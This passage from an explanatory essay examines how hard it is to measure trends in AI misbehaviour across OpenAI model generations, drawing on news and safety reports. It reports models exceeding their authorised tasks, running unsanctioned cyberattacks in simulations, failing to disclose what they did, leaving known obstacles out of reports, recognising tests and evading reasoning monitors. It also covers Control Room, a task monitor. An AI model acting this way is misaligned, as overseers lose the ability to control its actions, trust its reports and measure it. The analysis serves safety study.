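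OpenAI's recent models show how hard it is to measure a trend even between two generations. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite trend on a different test. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* says that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, over four times the 6.3% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may sometimes have detected that it was in a simulation.

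OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its authorised tasks without checking back and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

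The model had improved in another way, becoming less inclined to slack off when a task got difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from acting without permission. If the same training produced both changes, correcting one fault made another worse, and b includes the side effects of correction.

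Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This plan is a direct attempt to lower *a*, and its success depends on whether the cause lies in the base model or in the training that followed.

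OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it also built Control Room, a system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. Both measures can limit the harm a model does without changing its dispositions.

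The safety report for GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives little sign of correction. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because the baseline is GPT-6 Astra, these results can't show whether OpenAI corrected the faults it had found in GPT-6.1. The omissions suggest that honest reporting was still a problem, and Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating their cause.

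The new model also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean that developers are losing ground. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all test runs, but never when it recognises the test. If it recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 4% of the runs it takes to be real, and if it recognises 80% of them, that rate rises to 10% while the measured rate stays at 2%. OpenAI has not published the figures needed for this calculation on its own models, and recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour.
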